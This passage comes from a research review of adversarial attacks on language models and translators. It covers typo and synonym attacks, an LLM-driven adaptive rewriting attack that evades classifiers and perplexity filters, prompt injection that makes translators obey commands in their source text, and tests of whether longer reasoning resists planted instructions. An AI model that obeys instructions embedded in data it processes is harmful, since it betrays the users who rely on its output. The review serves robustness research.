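Size alone does not explain the pattern in the table. Swapped letters harmed the 1.2-billion-parameter version of M2M, an older multilingual translator, nearly as much as they harmed OPUS. NLLB's 1.3-billion-parameter version, also multilingual, did about as well as its 3.3-billion-parameter one. Training data is an obvious candidate for the difference between M2M and NLLB, but Peters and Martins didn't isolate its effect and leave the cause open.

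Keyboard errors also raised the average number of tokens per English word from 1.25 to 2.71 for OPUS and from 1.24 to 2.23 for GPT-3.5. Both models therefore split misspelled words into more tokens, but GPT-3.5 could usually still translate them. Its advantage was much smaller with Korean than with French. Swapped letters lowered GPT-3.5's score by 20.89 points and NLLB's by 22.89 from Korean to English, compared with 5.85 and 20.75 from French to English.

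### Why random errors are an easier test

Random typos show how a model copes with an average error, while an attacker looks for the worst one. Suppose that only 2% of the possible edits to a sentence cause a serious mistranslation. A random edit will nearly always be harmless. But an attacker who can try 100 independent edits will find at least one damaging edit with probability

1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.87

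Mozes and colleagues found the same contrast with RoBERTa, which withstood most random synonym swaps but far fewer of the most damaging ones.

A typo such as "hadns" still shows that the intended word is "hands", so correcting it helps. But if the altered sentence contains "hams", changing that word to "hands" produces a wrong translation.

Dubrovsky and colleagues tested word and character edits using attacks that search for damaging changes. Word substitutions with BAE lowered Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on MMLU from 69% to 53%, while character edits with DeepWordBug lowered it only to 61%. Mistral-7B's accuracy fell from 59% to 47% under both attacks. For Qwen2-7B under BAE, they report two different results, apparently for the same test: a fall from 74% to 52% in one place and to 69% in another. The comparison also favours BAE because a new word can change the correct answer to an exam question,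 and they report no human check for this.

The same caution applies to a test of Gemini 1.5 Flash in *Evaluating the Limits of Large Language Models in Multilingual Legal Reasoning* (2025). The model still answered simple reading questions fairly well after a program had given each word a 30% chance of being replaced with one of BERT's suggestions. But the program did not test which replacements hurt Gemini's performance most. ATO is the nearest thing to an optimised test for recent translators. It made texts harder for Gemini 3 Flash to translate but did not keep their original meaning.

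### Prompts instead of trained classifiers

A BERT-based sentiment classifier is trained on labelled reviews, from which it also learns which words happen to occur with each label. A large language model given only an instruction skips this training, so it might depend less on such words, but it also lacks training specific to the task.

Chrabąszcz, Lorenc and Seweryn (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs Robustness in Less Resourced Languages with Proxy Models*, provide a rough comparison in Polish. They trained a small RoBERTa classifier and used SHAP, a method that estimates how much each word contributes to a prediction, to find the words it relied on most. They then altered one to ten of these words in ten ways. Nine introduced misspellings or misplaced spaces, and the tenth replaced the word with a related word from a Polish counterpart of WordNet. They prompted three larger models to classify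 the altered texts.

The table shows accuracy on the original reviews and the average success rate over all ten kinds of edit. Allegro is an online shop whose reviews have ratings from one to five.

| Model | Allegro: accuracy | Allegro: success | Hotels and medicine: accuracy | Hotels and medicine: success | Products and universities: accuracy | Products and universities: success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
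| RoBERTa, trained | 62% | 25% | 89% | 6% | 72% | 14% |
| Bielik-7B, prompted | 50% | 16% | 40% | 25% | 33% | 35% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct, prompted | 49% | 13% | 68% | 2% | 66% | 6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, prompted | 47% | 27% | 69% | 3% | 67% | 10% |

Mistral was about twice as robust to the edits as RoBERTa, but the edits targeted the words most important to RoBERTa's predictions, not Mistral's. An attack that queried Mistral directly would probably do better. Llama was no more robust than RoBERTa on Allegro reviews, and Bielik, a model made for Polish, was much less robust on the other two sets. Bielik was also wrong about most of those reviews before the edits, so its few correct answers may have been easy to change.

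Replacing words with related ones did less damage than most misspellings. On Allegro, it changed 22% of Llama's correct answers, while keyboard errors changed 35%. On hotels and medicine, the figures were 1.3% and 5.1%. The program picked the replacements without checking their effect, so these results do not show that language models withstand synonyms. Some replacements were not synonyms, because the dictionary also links words to broader terms and to names of parts.

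The Polish results give no reason to think that replacing a trained classifier with a prompted language model makes sentiment analysis reliably harder to attack. All three prompted models were also less accurate than RoBERTa on ordinary reviews.

### Attacks written by language models

Language models can also write the attacks. Sultana, Rashid and colleagues (2025), in *From Insight to Exploit*, built an attack called Dynamic Deceptor that needs only the victim model's predicted label:

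1. A language model explains why the victim probably gave the text its label.
2. A second model turns the explanation into instructions for changing the text.
3. A third rewrites the text accordingly.
4. A fourth scores how similar the new text is to the original.
5. If the label hasn't changed or the similarity is too low, the process repeats with this feedback, for up to eight rounds.

The same language model can play all four parts. Sultana and colleagues compared this with PromptAttack, an earlier method in which a language model makes fixed kinds of edit, such as typos, synonym swaps and paraphrases, without adapting them to the victim. The victims were GPT-4o and Llama-3-70B, both working from prompts. These are the success rates:

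| Task | GPT-4o: fixed edits | GPT-4o: adaptive rewriting | Llama-3-70B: fixed edits | Llama-3-70B: adaptive rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spam text messages | 1.00% | 51.51% | 0.00% | 63.54% |
| Other spam | 0.00% | 47.36% | 0.00% | 61.28% |
| Hate speech | 0.00% | 96.81% | 1.14% | 98.88% |
| Toxic comments | 0.00% | 75.00% | 0.00% | 86.00% |
| False news claims | 1.15% | 65.48% | 0.00% | 100.00% |

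Fixed edits hardly ever fooled the models, which suggests that they cope well with ordinary variation in wording. Adaptive rewriting often worked, but it used feedback from the model under attack and could restructure whole sentences, so the table doesn't show how well a search limited to changing single words would work.

Many of the successful attacks may also have changed the correct label. Sultana and colleagues acknowledge that the rewritten hate speech and toxic comments were less aggressive, that spam often lost its links and phone numbers, and that some news claims gained invented scenarios which the similarity model did not penalise. A classifier not used in the attack also labelled every rewritten hate speech example harmless. The texts may no longer have been hateful, though Sultana and colleagues present this result as evidence that the attack transfers well. They report no human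 labels that would show whether the texts were still hateful.

A perplexity filter set to wrongly flag 1% of ordinary texts missed more than 90% of the texts rewritten by Dynamic Deceptor on every task. Defenders can therefore no longer count on awkward wording to reveal an attack, as it does with many TextFooler texts.

Human ratings give better evidence for the corresponding attack on translation. Zogaj and colleagues had people rate both the rewritten source texts and their translations. The translations were substantially worse, while the source texts' grammar and naturalness had declined only moderately. Among the 50 rewritten texts people rated, those with poorer grammar did not get significantly worse translations, so bad English does not explain the damage. But the translation models were NLLB and Helsinki, and Peters and Martins' results with OPUS, which comes from the same Helsinki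 group, show how much worse such models can do than newer ones.

### Following instructions instead of translating them

Language models tuned for translation obey instructions in the source text less often than general-purpose ones do. In Miceli-Barone and Sun's tests, a direct instruction cut the share of genuine translations from 93% to 65% for the tuned models, from 92% to 48% for general-purpose models (including GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3 70B), and from 91% to 76% for commercial online translators.

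The online translators lost most of this advantage when the attack also included an example question with its answer. They then translated 51% of the texts, about the same as the tuned models (52%), while the general-purpose models translated 36%.

A model that follows a command in the text it should translate fails differently from one that mistranslates "hams" as "hands", because it has parsed the source well enough to act on it. General-purpose models are good at both recovering misspelled words and following instructions, so progress against one failure needn't bring progress against the other. An attacker who can insert a command also doesn't need carefully chosen synonyms.

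### Reasoning before answering

Some models can spend more computation on a question by writing a longer chain of reasoning. Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025), in *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, tested whether this made two OpenAI models, o1-preview and o1-mini, harder to fool. In one task, the models had to solve an arithmetic problem and ignore any text between two markers, where the attacker inserted text meant to make them answer 42. Attacks on such tasks usually succeeded less often as the models reasoned for longer, and in many cases the success rate approached zero.

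More reasoning did not reliably help when the correct response was open to dispute. An attacker seeking harmful information could often word the request so that answering it did not clearly break the rules. Altered reviews can be similarly ambiguous. If an attack changes "great" to "decent", longer reasoning may not recover the original label, because the review has become less positive.

Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, found similar effects in open models. When they raised the limit on QwQ-32B's reasoning from 100 to 16,000 tokens, the share of planted instructions it correctly ignored rose from about 35% to 75%. Qwen3-8B's refusal rate for harmful requests stayed near 70% regardless of the limit.

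Wu and colleagues attribute the improvement mainly to their prompts, which told the model not to follow other instructions in the data. Longer reasoning gave the model more opportunity to apply that rule. This explanation doesn't apply to synonym attacks, which contain no instructions for the model to ignore. The model would instead have to judge the review as a whole and give less weight to one misleading word.

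*Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) proposes that extra reasoning helps more when the parts of an attacked input resemble the model's training data, and that already robust models therefore benefit most. If so, extra reasoning should help more when an attacker replaces a word in a review with an ordinary synonym than when the attacker adds gibberish to the end. But the paper's experiments, which include attacks on images, do not establish whether this is true for synonyms.

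Models trained on another model's reasoning can also score poorly. In the robustness tests of *aiXamine* (2025), DeepSeek Chat averaged 67.18, while R1-Qwen2.5-14B, a smaller model trained on reasoning text from DeepSeek-R1, averaged 7.93. The smaller model scored below 4 on eight of the ten tests. It may have scored this low because it often failed to give a usable answer, rather than because the attacks misled it.

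Written reasoning may have little influence on a model's answer in sentiment analysis. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) estimated how many of the reasoning steps that models wrote about SST-2 sentences were necessary to the answer. The share was below 18% for GPT-5.4, Claude Opus and DeepSeek-V3.2. For two DeepSeek-R1 models with 32 and 70 billion parameters, it was 39.8% and 35.6%, compared with more than 90% on mathematics problems. The sentences had not been attacked, and most were presumably easy to classify without any reasoning, so the steps might matter more after an attack.

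No one seems to have published an optimised synonym attack on a sentiment classifier that reasons before it answers, or on one built from a model released in 2026. Researchers could run the experiment inexpensively by using LBA to attack the same model with reasoning switched on and off, then asking people to label the altered reviews.
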